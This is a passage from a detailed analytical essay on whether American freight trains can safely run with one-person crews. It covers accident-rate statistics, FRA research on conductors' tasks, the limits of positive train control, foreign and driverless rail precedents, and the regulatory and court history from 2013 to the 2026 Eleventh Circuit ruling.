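The last column is based on a guess, because nobody publishes the mileage of American one-person trains. It assumes that 75 short lines, the FRA's estimate, each run one such train 50 miles a day, 250 days a year. With the short lines' figure of 420 railroads, the total would be about 5 million miles a year, and a doubling of the risk would show up in under 18 months.

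Data are lacking partly because accidents are rare and partly because the FRA hasn't collected mileage and crew size from short lines. If it had done so over the past decade, it could probably tell by now whether one-person trains there have twice as many accidents, but it could not tell whether they have 10 percent more. Even a 10 percent increase would fail the "as safe or safer" test, which has no margin.

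The baseline figure of 1.34 includes many accidents that a second person could do nothing about, and these tend to hide any effect of crew size. Counting only main-track handling accidents, which occur at a rate of 0.07 per million miles, would be more relevant but would take far longer, because the number of accident-free miles needed would rise from 2.2 million to 43 million.

Disasters like Lac-Mégantic are too rare for accident statistics to show whether crew size affects them. Suppose such an accident happens once in ten billion train miles. One-person trains would have to run 30 billion miles without one to show that they are no worse. The FRA's figures imply that all American trains ran roughly 700 million miles in 2013, so at that rate the whole network would need more than 40 years. The unions are right that regulators can't wait for statistics on this kind of accident, but for the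 same reason statistics can't show that two-person crews help prevent such disasters.

### What would settle it

If the large railroads ran 1 percent of the 2013 national mileage with one-person crews, or 7 million miles a year, they could detect a doubling of the risk of ordinary accidents in about 13 months. A good trial would assign one-person and two-person crews at random to similar trains on the same lines, so that the railroad couldn't give one-person crews the easier trains. It would record every mile, who was on the train, and whether a conductor was available on the ground. The trial would expose crews and towns to whatever extra risk there is. Starting without dangerous cargo could limit this, but the results would then apply less well to trains that carry it.

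The more useful evidence about rare disasters is how often crews make the mistakes that lead to them, because those mistakes are common enough to count. Suppose two-person crews fail to secure a parked train properly 10 percent of the time and lone engineers fail 15 percent of the time. About 540 surprise inspections of each kind of crew would usually be enough to detect that 50 percent increase. Detecting the same increase in accidents would take 22 million train miles. Regulators could also count missed signals, automatic PTC braking and the time it takes to clear a blocked crossing. Someone would still have to estimate how often each of these leads to an accident.

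The Canadian Board's hand-brake survey was a small study of this kind and is probably the most direct evidence on crew size in the record. Its results favoured two-person crews, though it covered one badly run railway. MMA could have learned more from its own inspections. Its supervisors regularly counted hand brakes but seldom watched an engineer test whether the brakes would hold. From 2009 until the accident, they did not check any Canadian employee on that test. In 2012 they checked American employees on it twice, and the employees failed both times.

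## Whether machines can do the second person's work

Accident counts can't yet show whether one-person trains are less safe, and much of the dispute is therefore about what the conductor does. If a railroad could list all of a conductor's tasks and show who or what would do each one instead, a regulator could judge a smaller crew without waiting decades for accident data. Researchers working for the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) had described most of those tasks by 2012.

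### What crews told the researchers

The FRA paid for two studies that used cognitive task analysis, in which researchers interview experienced workers, and sometimes watch them, to find out what a job requires people to notice, remember and decide. The method is good at uncovering habits that rulebooks don't mention.

For *Technology Implications of a Cognitive Task Analysis for Locomotive Engineers* (2009), Roth and Multer visited seven sites between 2000 and 2005, five of which were testing early versions of positive train control (PTC). They rode in locomotive cabs and interviewed engineers, conductors and instructors.

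Rosenhand, Roth and Multer (2012) studied the other crew member, the conductor, in *Cognitive and Collaborative Demands of Freight Conductor Activities*. After talking to officials and training managers, they interviewed 17 people who knew the work first-hand. Four taught at a national training academy, eleven worked at two Union Pacific yards in Texas, and two were conductors in mountain territory, interviewed by phone.

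The main finding was that the conductor and the engineer operate as a "joint cognitive system", meaning they share the looking, remembering and deciding so closely that they work as a unit, whatever their formal duties. While the engineer drives, the conductor handles the radio and warns of hills and speed limits ahead. From the other side of the cab, the conductor may see a signal or a trespasser slightly sooner. If one doesn't know a stretch of line well, the other often does.

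In one incident, a crew saw a car driving over a road crossing ahead and thought it would clear the tracks in time. Then the conductor noticed that its reversing lights were on and warned the engineer. The train couldn't stop before hitting the car, but the warning gave the engineer time to slow down.

Some of the teamwork is physical. A knuckle, the hinged steel part of a coupler, weighs about 75 pounds. Experienced conductors avoid carrying a spare along the train by dropping it beside the locomotive and having the engineer pull forward until the broken coupler reaches it. A lone engineer could try this, but would have to judge the distance from the cab, secure the train and walk back.

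Interviews like these work well for finding tasks but are a poor way to measure how much safer a second person makes a train. Only five of the 17 people interviewed were working freight conductors, and two of those five were also state legislative directors for their union. The researchers looked for recurring themes and had no one-person trains to compare. Roth and Multer wrote that they had assumed crews would stay the same size.

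In 2019 the FRA said these reports did not show that one-person trains were less safe. It later said that its 2019 decision had given too little weight to the concerns in them (Federal Railroad Administration, 2022). The 2019 statement was accurate, but the later view is more sensible. The reports describe how conductors catch mistakes, which is a reason to expect more mistakes without them, even if nobody knows how many more.

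Conductors and trainers also said in the interviews that a conductor can take up to five years to become an expert. Until then, a conductor may hesitate to challenge an experienced engineer or to pull the emergency brake, so requiring a second person on the train doesn't guarantee a useful second opinion.

### Eight things PTC does not do

Positive train control (PTC) takes over part of the conductor's work by guarding against collisions, excessive speed, entry into work zones and wrongly set switches. Rosenhand and colleagues expected it to remind engineers of upcoming signals, speed limits and work zones, and to brake if they didn't.

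In its 2022 proposal, the FRA listed eight of the conductor's functions that PTC does not perform. They fall into three rough groups, depending on whether the conductor could be replaced by a device, by staff elsewhere, or by someone at the train. The FRA did not group them this way.

| Function | Most plausible replacement | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Checking that the engineer is alert, sober and not using a phone | A device: an alerter, or a camera facing the engineer | Nobody is there to act at once |
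| Updating the list of cars after a pickup or drop-off | A device, with office staff checking | The record may not match the train |
| Watching the way ahead when the locomotive pushes from behind | A device: a camera on the leading car | The picture may be poor or the link may fail |
| Filling gaps in the engineer's knowledge and diagnosing faults | Staff elsewhere: an expert on the radio | The expert can't inspect the train |
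| Helping when PTC fails or the train leaves PTC territory | Staff elsewhere: someone who joins the train | The train must wait or run without help |
| Securing the train with hand brakes | A person at the train | A lone engineer must leave the controls |
| Guarding a road crossing, or splitting a train to clear it | A person at the train, with another at the controls | Help may arrive too late |
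| Helping the engineer keep a lookout at restricted speed | A person in the cab | One pair of eyes may miss an obstacle |

Devices could keep records fairly easily, but they are less convincing as a check on the engineer. The Federal Railroad Administration accepted that a camera might deter an engineer from using a phone, but pointed out that a colleague could act faster. It suggested that supervisors might meet lone engineers in person at the start and end of a shift, which could catch someone who arrives drunk but not someone who falls ill partway through.

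Restricted speed is an example of what PTC leaves to people. This rule, which applies on some track, requires an engineer to go slowly enough to stop within half the distance they can see, and never faster than a fixed limit, usually 15 or 20 miles per hour. If the limit is 15 and the train is doing 10, PTC will not stop it from hitting cars left on the line, so the engineer has to see them and brake.

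Setting hand brakes requires someone on the ground. One mountain conductor told Rosenhand and colleagues that a 14,000-ton grain train on a 2 percent grade needs 60 hand brakes. In the Canadian tests after Lac-Mégantic, one person took about 44 seconds to set each extra hand brake, so 60 would take about 44 minutes. The conductor thought even an hour would be very fast, and said that a couple of hours was typical in good weather and that two feet of snow would make the job harder.

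Somebody has to be at the train to set hand brakes, but that person need not have been riding on it. This is the strongest argument for the railroads' plan to put conductors in trucks. However, steep lines, where trains need the most hand brakes, are often the hardest to reach. The mountain conductor, for example, worked where no roads run beside the track.

The two-person rule doesn't guarantee every function in the table either, because it lets the second crew member ride outside the controlling cab. Someone in a trailing locomotive can still set hand brakes but can't watch the track ahead or notice that the engineer looks unwell. The rule therefore doesn't strictly require the "second pair of eyes" that some supporters rely on to defend it.

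The FRA's list also leaves out training. Most engineers start as conductors and learn the job by working beside an engineer. If railroads stopped using conductors on the main line, new engineers would start with less experience, and nobody would be in the cab to help them. Simulators and longer training could make up for some of this, but the railroads' estimates of savings should account for their cost.

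Rosenhand and colleagues advised any railroad considering one-person crews to list the tasks in both jobs in detail, work out which ones PTC covers, and then study the engineer's new job as a whole. That last step is the easiest to neglect, because each task may be manageable on its own even if one person can't handle several at once. The 2024 rule's risk assessment requires a similar list of tasks.

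### Breakdowns and long trains

PTC does not work on every trip. In *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026), the Eleventh Circuit noted that the FRA had relied partly on planned and unplanned outages, and on "initialization failures, cut outs, and malfunctions". An initialization failure means that the system did not start up properly for a trip, and a cut out means that it has been disconnected.

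In some circumstances a train may keep running after PTC fails, which would leave a lone engineer with neither PTC nor a colleague. Norfolk Southern's promise to send a second person deals with most of this risk, provided the train stops or slows until that person arrives.

The size of the risk depends on how often PTC fails. Suppose it failed on one trip in 200 (an invented figure). A railroad running 1,000 one-person trains a day would run five of them with neither working PTC nor a second crew member. That might be acceptable if those trains had to run slowly, but much less so if they could continue at normal speed.

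Railroads already collect figures that would give a better estimate. According to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Quarterly Reports of Positive Train Control System Performance* (2024), they must report failures and identify the part of the system that caused them. They also count the times when PTC intervened and probably prevented an accident. The U.S. Department of Transportation has dropped a duplicate report that railroads filed twice a year, but the quarterly one remains.

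If the Federal Railroad Administration matched the count of accidents prevented by positive train control (PTC) with crew size and mileage, it could see whether PTC prevents more accidents per mile for lone engineers than for two-person crews.

Other problems have cheaper solutions. If the radio in the lead locomotive fails, a two-person crew can send someone to a second locomotive to talk to the dispatcher while the engineer keeps driving. A lone engineer can't do that, but a spare radio would probably be enough. The Federal Railroad Administration also worried that a lone engineer might have to stop on a steep hill to take a binding instruction by radio. The railroad could send the instruction to a screen instead, although the engineer would then have one more thing to read.

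Train length makes several of these problems worse. Walking to the back of a three-mile train at two miles per hour takes an hour and a half, and the walk back takes just as long. If only one person is on board, the controls are unattended for three hours.

On a mountain line, the conductor may have to make that walk when the locomotive loses radio contact with the device at the rear of the train. On flat ground, a train that loses contact can usually continue at 30 miles per hour. In the mountains, the conductors said, it may go only one more train length before it has to stop so the conductor can find the fault.

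A railroad could reduce these problems by running its one-person trains shorter, though it would then need more trains and more engineers.

### A lone engineer's attention

Automation can make a lone engineer less attentive by giving them too much to look at, or by working so well that they stop checking.

Roth and Multer found good evidence of the first problem. Engineers trying to stay on schedule without triggering the automatic brakes watched their screens closely as they approached a speed restriction. One caught himself doing this on a curve where people often trespassed. Users of one system said they looked at the screen less after about a month, but several engineers said that even with experience they couldn't look outside as much as they needed to.

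Alarms were another distraction. During test runs, one system had trouble locating the train and set off an alarm that the engineer had to silence repeatedly. This took two people, one to press the buttons and one to drive. On another system, restarting after an automatic stop was so complicated that crews usually got the dispatcher's permission to continue without the system.

These were prototypes, and railroads have had two decades to improve them. Roth and Multer thought PTC would probably reduce accidents overall. They also cited simulator studies in which engineers drove more safely with displays that showed the track ahead. Such a display does part of the conductor's job because the engineer no longer has to remember the next speed limit. The early complaints are a reason to test current equipment with one person in the cab, but they don't show that it would fail.

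The second problem, complacency, is harder to remove through design. On 19 September 1997 a high-speed passenger train heading for London passed two caution signals and a red one at Southall and hit a freight train. Seven passengers died and 139 people were injured. The cab had a device that normally sounded a warning at such signals, but it was broken. The driver, who was alone in the cab, remembered getting his bag ready for arrival. In the official inquiry's view, drivers tended to become dependent on the device, and its failure contributed to the accident.

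A colleague might well have noticed the signals, but a simpler precaution would have been not to run the train at full speed with a broken warning device. A railroad running one-person freight trains could take the same precaution when PTC is broken, without putting anyone else on board.

A working device can also lose its effect. In an Italian case that Roth and Multer describe, a driver pressed a button to acknowledge a stop warning without taking the warning in. The system used the same sound and button for a milder warning that usually proved unnecessary, so drivers had learned to silence it automatically. Drivers can also learn to respond to alerters without thinking.

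A conductor talking with the engineer is a better check on the engineer's alertness than a button, if the conductor is awake and paying attention. Long shifts and unpredictable schedules tire both of them. The conductors in the FRA's study said that keeping each other awake was an important part of the job. This is a reason to have two people, but also a sign of how badly railroads schedule them. The Indiana Rail Road's shorter shifts and regular working weeks address the cause of the fatigue more directly than a second person does.

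### Who watches the doors: Britain and New York

Britain has run some passenger trains with only a driver since the 1980s. The guard used to check that nobody was caught in the doors before a train left a station. Mirrors and screens on the platform let drivers make this check themselves, and many newer trains have cameras along their sides that feed screens in the cab. The guard's other main safety job was to protect a stranded train by walking back along the line to warn other trains. A radio link to the signaller, who can stop those trains, has largely replaced this job.

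In 2016 Southern, which runs commuter trains south of London, planned to have drivers close the doors on more of its routes and to turn guards into "on-board supervisors". The guards' union, the RMT, began strikes that April, and the dispute continued into 2018. In January 2017 the Office of Rail and Road found Southern's method safe, provided the company had suitable equipment, proper procedures and competent staff. The Rail Safety and Standards Board, an industry body, had concluded that driver-only operation created no new types of accident but might change how likely or serious some of them were.

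The second finding is more useful than either side's slogans because it allows that a well-equipped driver-only train could be safer than an old train with a guard, and a badly equipped one less safe. The drivers' union settled in November 2017, agreeing that a second safety-trained person would normally be on the train but that it could run without one in exceptional circumstances. This kept most of the benefit of a second person without requiring a train to be cancelled whenever that person was missing.

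American freight railroads can learn very little from Southern's cameras, since freight trains have no passenger doors. British freight trains are a closer match because they normally carry only a driver. But they are generally less than half a mile long, so the driver can walk to the back in about 15 minutes, and they run on fenced lines. The Federal Railroad Administration considers most foreign railways a poor comparison for reasons like these. It also found that the available foreign data did not separate one-person trains from others.

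American passenger trains are another partial precedent. At the time of Roth and Multer's study, Amtrak allowed an engineer to work alone in the cab on runs of up to six hours on signalled track in the Northeast Corridor, while the conductor rode in the coaches. Amtrak had therefore accepted the loss of a second person keeping watch in the cab but kept someone available for emergencies, roughly the opposite of what a freight railroad would do if it stationed its conductors in trucks.

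Most New York subway trains still have an operator at the front and a conductor who works the doors from the middle. In 2025 the state legislature passed a bill to require the conductor, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it that December. The veto did not remove any conductors, because a labour agreement with the transit agency still protected their jobs at the start of 2026.

As in Britain, cameras can replace much of the conductor's view of the doors, but they can't lead several hundred people out of a smoky tunnel. Whether one operator could do that depends on how quickly other staff could get there. Freight railroads face the same question with a blocked crossing.

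### Driverless trains on closed tracks

Unattended metros run with no crew on board, mainly because changes to the railway have removed much of what a driver would have to look for. Before Paris converted Line 1 of its metro to driverless trains, it fitted doors along the platform edges so that passengers could not fall or climb onto the track. Vancouver's SkyTrain, which opened in 1985, uses sensors to detect people on the line. Tunnels, viaducts and fences keep out cars.

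Staff in control rooms and staff who travel around the system take over the remaining work. This is practical because stations are close together and the trains are much alike. An American freight line meets few of those conditions, and it may have hundreds of road crossings and share its track with other companies' trains. A railroad could fence one short route and rebuild its crossings, but doing this across its network would cost far more than it could save on conductors.

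Rio Tinto's iron ore railway in Western Australia is a better test because its driverless trains are long and heavy. They show that a computer can control such a train over hundreds of miles. But the company also owns the mines and the port, and the same cars stay together as they run back and forth, so nobody has to rearrange them on the way. The Federal Railroad Administration made a similar point about one-person industrial railways abroad that serve a single origin and destination.

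The driving transfers from Rio Tinto's railway, but the conductor's work depends much more on the setting. An American coal train running from one mine to one power station might come fairly close to Rio Tinto's conditions. A mixed train that drops off cars at a dozen customers would not, because somebody has to uncouple the cars, set their brakes and check the rest of the train.

An accident on a nearby ore railway shows what can happen when a person working alone has to leave the cab. In November 2018, the driver of a loaded BHP train in Western Australia climbed down to inspect it, and the train ran away with nobody on board. It travelled about 57 miles before controllers deliberately derailed it. Nobody was hurt, largely because the line crosses empty country. The controllers could watch the train and choose where it crashed, but they could not apply its brakes.

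### Trials of driverless rail vehicles

American companies are also trying to eliminate the conductor's tasks by replacing conventional trains with other vehicles. Parallel Systems, a California company, builds self-driving, battery-powered vehicles that carry shipping containers. In early 2025 the FRA approved a staged trial on two Georgia short lines, the Georgia Central and the Heart of Georgia. The Georgia Central is also one of the two railroads that have applied to run ordinary trains with one person.

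Several of the functions on the FRA's list are easier to replace on small vehicles. Small vehicles can stop in a much shorter distance than a long train, are less likely to block a crossing, and have far less equipment to inspect if they break down. They still need to detect people and cars on the track, and somebody has to reach them when they fail.

If the trial succeeds, it will be good evidence that small automated vehicles can share a quiet line with other trains. It will provide much less evidence about a 150-car freight train, where a single broken coupler can leave half the train standing on a hill.

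## Who must prove what: the American rule from 2013 to 2026

Nobody has good data on whether one-person trains are less safe, so much of the American dispute is about who bears the burden of proof, and so loses if there isn't enough evidence. The FRA admitted in 2016 that it had no conclusive data either way. The data have improved little since then, though the FRA has withdrawn one two-person rule and adopted another, and two appeals courts have reviewed its decisions.

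Who has to prove their case depends largely on whether one starts from federal law or from existing practice. Federal law had no crew-size rule, and the law firm Holland & Knight (2022) notes that the FRA had never publicly considered regulating crew size before 2016. Someone who starts from the law will therefore ask the unions to justify a rule. But almost every main-line train already had a crew of two, so someone who starts from practice will ask the railroads to justify removing the conductor.

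### The 2016 proposal

In August 2013, a month after Lac-Mégantic, the FRA asked its Railroad Safety Advisory Committee to review whether crew size affected safety. Railroads, unions, suppliers and state officials sit on the committee. Its working group met five times between October 2013 and March 2014, but couldn't agree on a recommendation or find conclusive data.

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) then went ahead alone with a proposal in March 2016. In it, the agency said it could not provide "reliable or conclusive statistical data" on whether one-person crews were safer or less safe than larger ones, but it gave several reasons for acting anyway. It often lacked the information to use its emergency powers, and it thought it wrong to wait for an emergency. Other countries required government approval for one-person trains. The agency also wanted the public to have a voice in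 the decision.

The FRA offered two versions of the rule, which differed mainly in who bore the burden of proof. In one, a railroad would need the agency's approval to start running one-person trains. In the other, a railroad officer would certify that the company had analysed the hazards, and the trains could start at once. The FRA could stop them later if it found they weren't safe enough. If nobody had good evidence, a railroad could remove the conductor only under the second version.

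In the proposal, the FRA also avoided estimating how many accidents a crew rule would prevent. Instead, it estimated that the rule would cost between $7.65 million and $40.86 million over ten years, and calculated that the rule would have to prevent one death to justify the low estimate and five to justify the high one. This is a sensible way to think about rare accidents, but it doesn't show that the rule would save any lives.

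### The 2019 withdrawal and the states

In May 2019, during the first Trump administration, the Federal Railroad Administration withdrew the proposal, writing that its 2016 admission "still holds true today". It had reviewed 17 years of accident reports and could not identify any accident to a one-person train that a larger crew would have prevented. It also acknowledged that it could not compare accident rates, because it didn't know how many miles one-person and two-person trains had run.

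The American Action Forum, a think tank, praised the decision in *FRA Crew Size Withdrawal Holds Lessons for Other Regulators* (2019) and argued that regulators should not act without evidence that their solution will address a problem. The withdrawal is easy to defend on that principle.

The FRA also declared that its decision to withdraw the proposal would override all state laws on crew size. It relied on a doctrine called negative preemption, under which a federal agency's finding that no rule is appropriate can prevent states from making one. By the FRA's count, nine states had crew-size laws, and legislators in 30 had proposed them since 2015.

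The FRA's own example shows the weakness of this argument. In 1983 it concluded that strobe and oscillating lights on locomotives were ineffective at reducing accidents at road crossings, and declined to require them. A court later held that states couldn't require them either. In 2019 the FRA only lacked evidence that a second crew member improved safety, which is a much weaker reason than the 1983 finding for stopping a state from being more cautious.

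The FRA also expected railroads to consider the risks of smaller crews in their "risk reduction programs", which are company-wide plans for finding and managing hazards. But its rule requiring large freight railroads to have such programs was still a proposal.

### The Ninth Circuit's ruling

The states of Washington and Nevada, along with California's utilities regulator, challenged the withdrawal, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit struck the withdrawal down on 23 February 2021. Writing for the court, Judge Consuelo Callahan (2021), in *Transp. Div. of Int'l Ass'n-SMART v. FRA*, accepted that the FRA could drop its proposal. But in the court's view, by also trying to abolish the states' minimums, the agency had in effect adopted a national one-person crew rule, which a lack of data could not support.

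The term "one-person crew rule" is slightly misleading, because the FRA left railroads free to use larger crews and tried to stop states from requiring more than one person. The court's reasoning still holds, because the FRA needed a reason to override the states and missing data was not a sufficient one.

The FRA had also made a procedural mistake by not giving the states a proper chance to comment. Nobody reading a proposal to require two-person crews could reasonably have expected the agency to abolish state laws that already required them.

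Callahan also found the FRA's safety reasoning thin. The agency had not discussed fatigue. It had answered concerns about disabled trains by saying that a well-planned procedure could bring help quickly, but it didn't require railroads to have one. The court doubted that any plan could get help to a mountain pass quickly in winter.

Judge Morgan Christen agreed with the result but would have relied only on the lack of notice, so two of the three judges joined the court's criticism of the evidence. The Washington State Attorney General's Office announced that the state could enforce its own crew law again in the meantime.

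### The FRA changes its mind

In its 2022 proposal, the FRA said that its 2019 decision had "overweighted a lack of safety data". When it issued the final rule in 2024, it said it had changed its position partly because it had reconsidered the older research on how conductors and engineers work together. It also cited longer trains, a rising rate of human-error accidents and uncertainty about new technology as new reasons for caution.

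The FRA still didn't have enough data to put a dollar value on the rule's safety benefits, so it described them in words. The evidence had changed much less since 2019 than the agency's view of who had to provide it. A large railroad would now have to show that a one-person train was safe enough before running it.

The FRA rejected the option of doing nothing, partly because it would then have had little information about railroads' precautions. That is a good reason to make railroads report their plans and mileage, but the agency could have required those reports without also requiring two-person crews.

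The FRA again said that it expected to preempt state crew laws, this time by setting a national minimum crew size rather than by having none. The 2026 decision on the rule mentions this expectation but doesn't settle whether the agency is right, so it remains unclear how far states can still enforce their own laws.

### Why the Eleventh Circuit upheld the rule

Six railroads and two trade associations challenged the 2024 rule. On 11 August 2026, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit rejected all their arguments by two votes to one. Judge Robin Rosenbaum wrote the opinion, and Judge Embry Kidd joined it.

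The Association of American Railroads (AAR) and its allies argued that the FRA had no power to make the rule. Under a 1970 law, the transportation secretary, "as necessary, shall prescribe regulations" for every area of railroad safety. The railroads read this to mean that each rule must be essential to safety. On that reading, the FRA couldn't require a second crew member without showing that the second person made trains safer.

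The majority read the same words, "as necessary", as giving the agency more freedom. Without them, the law would order the secretary to regulate every area of railroad safety that existing law did not cover. The phrase lets the secretary decide when a rule is needed and does not set a standard of evidence. A rule only has to be reasonably related to the law's purpose, which is safety.

The railroads also cited a 1980 Supreme Court case about the carcinogen benzene, in which four justices said that the federal workplace safety agency had to find a significant risk before it could limit workers' exposure. The majority in the crew-rule case saw two main differences. The workplace law required that agency to deal with the most serious hazards first, while the railroad law has no such ranking. The workplace agency had also never found that its limit was reasonably necessary, whereas the FRA had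 concluded that the crew rule was necessary for safety.

That left the question of whether the FRA had used its power reasonably. The AAR did not raise this in its opening brief, so the court held that it had given up the argument. A footnote suggests that the omission may have been tactical, because judges decide for themselves how far an agency's power extends but defer heavily to the agency on how it uses that power.

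The court considered the question anyway and sided with the FRA. It said that agencies don't need "gold-standard quantitative data" before they act, and it accepted four grounds for the rule:

- Freight trains were getting longer and human-error accidents more frequent, so railroads should make big changes carefully.
- Research on how crews think and work together raised concerns about one person working alone.
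- Positive train control (PTC) was still fairly new and sometimes failed.
- Train crews, firefighters and others had described how a second person prevents accidents or helps after them.

The first ground is the weakest, because almost all main-line freight trains had two people on board before and after the accident rate rose. The majority answered that the public comments linked the rise to crew size. The comments show that a second person can catch mistakes, but they can't explain why accidents increased on trains that already had one.

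The research and the testimony are better grounds because they identify specific tasks that somebody would still have to do. The railroads called the testimony "anecdotes", but the court held that public comments can be a sound basis for a rule.

The majority also held that a regulator may act before accidents happen. It quoted a 2009 opinion by Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice: "An agency need not suffer the flood before building the levee." That reasoning holds for rare disasters, but the FRA could have counted everyday errors, such as setting too few hand brakes, without waiting for a crash.

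The AAR had argued that, before regulating, the FRA should have followed the National Transportation Safety Board's 2016 advice to record the number of people in the cab in each accident. The majority replied that the Board never told the FRA to wait for the data before regulating. That is correct, although by 2024 the FRA had had eight years to collect the data.

The court also held the lack of data against the railroads. It said they had not identified any evidence that a two-person crew makes trains less safe, or that crew size makes no difference. In the earlier proceeding, the AAR had submitted a risk assessment by the consulting firm ICF, which found almost no difference in accident rates between one-person and two-person trains where PTC was fully working. The opinion doesn't mention this assessment. It is the kind of evidence the court said was missing, though it isn't strong evidence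 because it is an estimate the industry commissioned.

### Judge Branch's dissent

Judge Elizabeth Branch dissented and would have thrown the rule out. Her main objection was that the FRA looked at largely the same evidence in 2019 and 2024 and reached opposite conclusions without properly explaining why. Her dissent does not depend on a demand for perfect statistics. According to the National Taxpayers Union, President Trump appointed Branch, and Presidents Obama and Biden appointed the two judges in the majority.

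An American agency may change its policy if it acknowledges the change and gives good reasons. It doesn't have to prove that the new reasons are better than the old ones. But it must explain the change in more detail if the new policy rests on facts that contradict its earlier findings.

The majority held that this doctrine did not apply, because the Ninth Circuit had vacated the 2019 withdrawal, which left no policy to change. Branch replied that the FRA itself had said it was changing its position, and that a court can cancel an order's legal effect without erasing the factual findings in it. The Ninth Circuit had never rejected the finding that the evidence didn't justify a two-person rule.

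Branch's argument is more persuasive. The doctrine exists to make agencies explain themselves, and the FRA needed to explain its reversal whether or not its earlier decision was still in force. But the majority also held that the FRA's explanation was good enough even if the doctrine applied, so Branch's point doesn't settle the case.

Branch then checked the FRA's evidence that circumstances had changed since 2019. The agency's evidence of longer trains came from a government study from May 2019, the month of the withdrawal, which used data from 2008 to 2017. Its evidence of uncertainty about technology came from a 2009 report that it had considered in 2019 and found insufficient. The rise in human-error accidents was partly new, but the FRA had not connected it to crew size.

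This is the strongest part of the dissent, because anyone can check it by following the same citations. The majority can partly answer it on technology, since railroads finished installing PTC only at the end of 2020. Otherwise, the FRA justifies its change of mind mostly by giving the old research more weight than it did before.

Branch found this insufficient because the agency never explained why reports it had once found inadequate now justified a rule. The majority thought it reasonable for the FRA to reconsider research that the Ninth Circuit had faulted it for neglecting. An agency can legitimately decide that the same uncertain evidence calls for more caution than it once thought. It would be more honest to present this as a change in how much risk it will accept than as a response to new facts.

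After the ruling, Michael Coleman, the president of the SMART union, said that having two qualified workers on a crew was "just common sense", according to FreightWaves' *Federal court upholds challenge to FRA's two-person rail crew rule*. Branch had criticised the FRA for relying on much the same idea. Common sense is a fair reason to expect that a second person helps, but we can't use it to work out how much they help or whether the help is worth the cost.

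### What the rule costs

The judges also disagreed about costs. In 2016 the FRA estimated that its proposal would cost up to $27.7 million over ten years. In 2024 it put the cost of the final rule at $6.6 million. The railroads said the estimate had fallen by about 75 percent largely because the agency had stopped counting labour costs.

The majority showed this was wrong. After allowing for exceptions, the 2016 estimate included only $2.01 million for employing second crew members, less than a tenth of the difference between the two figures. Most of the 2016 total was for safety measures the FRA expected to require of railroads starting one-person trains.

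Another problem with the railroads' comparison is that $27.7 million was the top of a range that started at $5.2 million, and the 2024 estimate falls within that range.

But the 2024 estimate left out the wages that railroads would keep paying because of the rule. The FRA reasoned that railroads with two-person crews would have no new costs, and that any railroad wanting to save on wages could apply for special approval. Branch pointed out that a railroad must keep paying the second person while it waits for a decision, and afterwards if the FRA refuses. The FRA had also said at the court hearing that it expected two-person crews to remain the general rule.

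Branch is right that the cost is not zero. The majority called the railroads' fears about special approval speculation, but assuming that railroads could avoid the whole cost was also speculative.

The actual amount is much harder to estimate. The majority noted that the industry's figures came from studies of the 2016 proposal, which would have permanently banned one-person crews on some hazardous trains. Because labour agreements still protect the second crew member's job on the large railroads, the FRA could have published a range that started near zero and rose as those agreements expired.

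Such a range could have changed the conclusion about whether the rule is worthwhile. The FRA's 2016 break-even figures imply that it valued each prevented death at roughly $8 million to $10 million. At that value, the rule would justify the AAR's estimate of $264.7 million in lost savings over ten years if it prevented about 30 deaths in that period. Preventing one disaster the size of Lac-Mégantic, which killed 47 people, would be enough. But at the highest of Stephens's estimates, $1.97 billion a year, the rule would have to prevent around 200 deaths every year, or more than four such disasters.

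Neither opinion includes this calculation, and the law doesn't require the FRA to show that a safety rule's benefits exceed its costs. Branch accepted this, but argued that an agency can't leave out an obvious cost once it chooses to publish a cost-benefit analysis and rely on it.

### Does the side that wants change always lose?

These decisions suggest that when data are missing, the side that has to justify a change tends to lose. The table compares the starting point for each decision.

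| Decision | Starting point | Who needed evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 proposal | Two people on most trains | Railroads that wanted one-person trains | The FRA proposed a two-person default |
| 2019 withdrawal | No federal rule | Supporters of a minimum | The FRA dropped its proposal |
| 2021 Ninth Circuit ruling | State crew laws | The FRA, for overriding them | The FRA lost |
| 2024 rule | Two people on most trains | Railroads that wanted one-person trains | The FRA adopted a two-person default |
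| 2026 Eleventh Circuit majority | Two people on most trains | Railroads | The railroads lost |
| 2026 dissent | The FRA's 2019 findings | The FRA, for departing from them | The FRA would have lost |

The side that needed evidence lost each time, and Branch's dissent fits this pattern. She started from the FRA's 2019 findings, which made the agency the side seeking a change, and she did not claim to know that one-person trains were safe.

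The pattern is partly circular, though, because it depends largely on the choice of starting point. The FRA was also making a change in 2024, when it wrote the first federal crew minimum, and it won without conclusive data. The majority could treat the railroads as the side seeking change only because it looked at existing practice on trains and not at what federal law had previously required.

Besides missing data, procedure and judicial deference explain some of the results in the table. In 2021 the FRA lost partly because it had not given proper notice, and it would have lost on that point even with excellent statistics. In 2026 the railroads failed to raise one of their better arguments in time. Courts also defer to agencies, so when both sides have thin evidence, the agency has an advantage if it follows the procedures and explains its decision.

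Current practice is the most sensible starting point for a safety decision, because a train's risk depends on who is on board, not on whether a regulation mentions them. Even from that starting point, the railroads need not supply all the evidence. They control the trains and can run trials, while the FRA can require every railroad to report its mileage and crew sizes.

### How a later regulator could repeal the rule

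The 2026 ruling protects the FRA's decision, but it doesn't make the rule permanent. If "as necessary" lets the agency decide when a rule is needed, a future administrator can use the same discretion to decide that this one isn't. Judges would then ask only whether the FRA had reasonably explained the repeal.

A repeal would still be harder to defend than a decision never to regulate. The 2024 rule is in force, so nobody could say that no policy existed to change, which is what the majority said of the 2019 withdrawal. The FRA would have to acknowledge the reversal and explain why research that justified caution in 2024 no longer did. It would also have to answer the main safety concerns in the public comments, which it failed to do in 2019. Congress has told the agency to treat safety as its highest priority, so relying on lower labour costs alone would be risky.

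The best support for a repeal would be new evidence, such as a good record from one-person trains that the FRA had approved or several years of reliable PTC. Without new evidence, the agency could say that it now weighs the same evidence differently, and the majority accepted a similar explanation in 2026. Branch's stricter approach would make a repeal on those grounds harder to defend, so the railroads might regret winning on Branch's reasoning if a friendlier FRA later tried to repeal the rule.

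The majority set a high bar for claims of reliance, including any that unions could make on the grounds that train crews had come to rely on the rule. It held that the three years between the 2019 withdrawal and the 2022 proposal were too short to count, and cited a Supreme Court case that involved decades of reliance.

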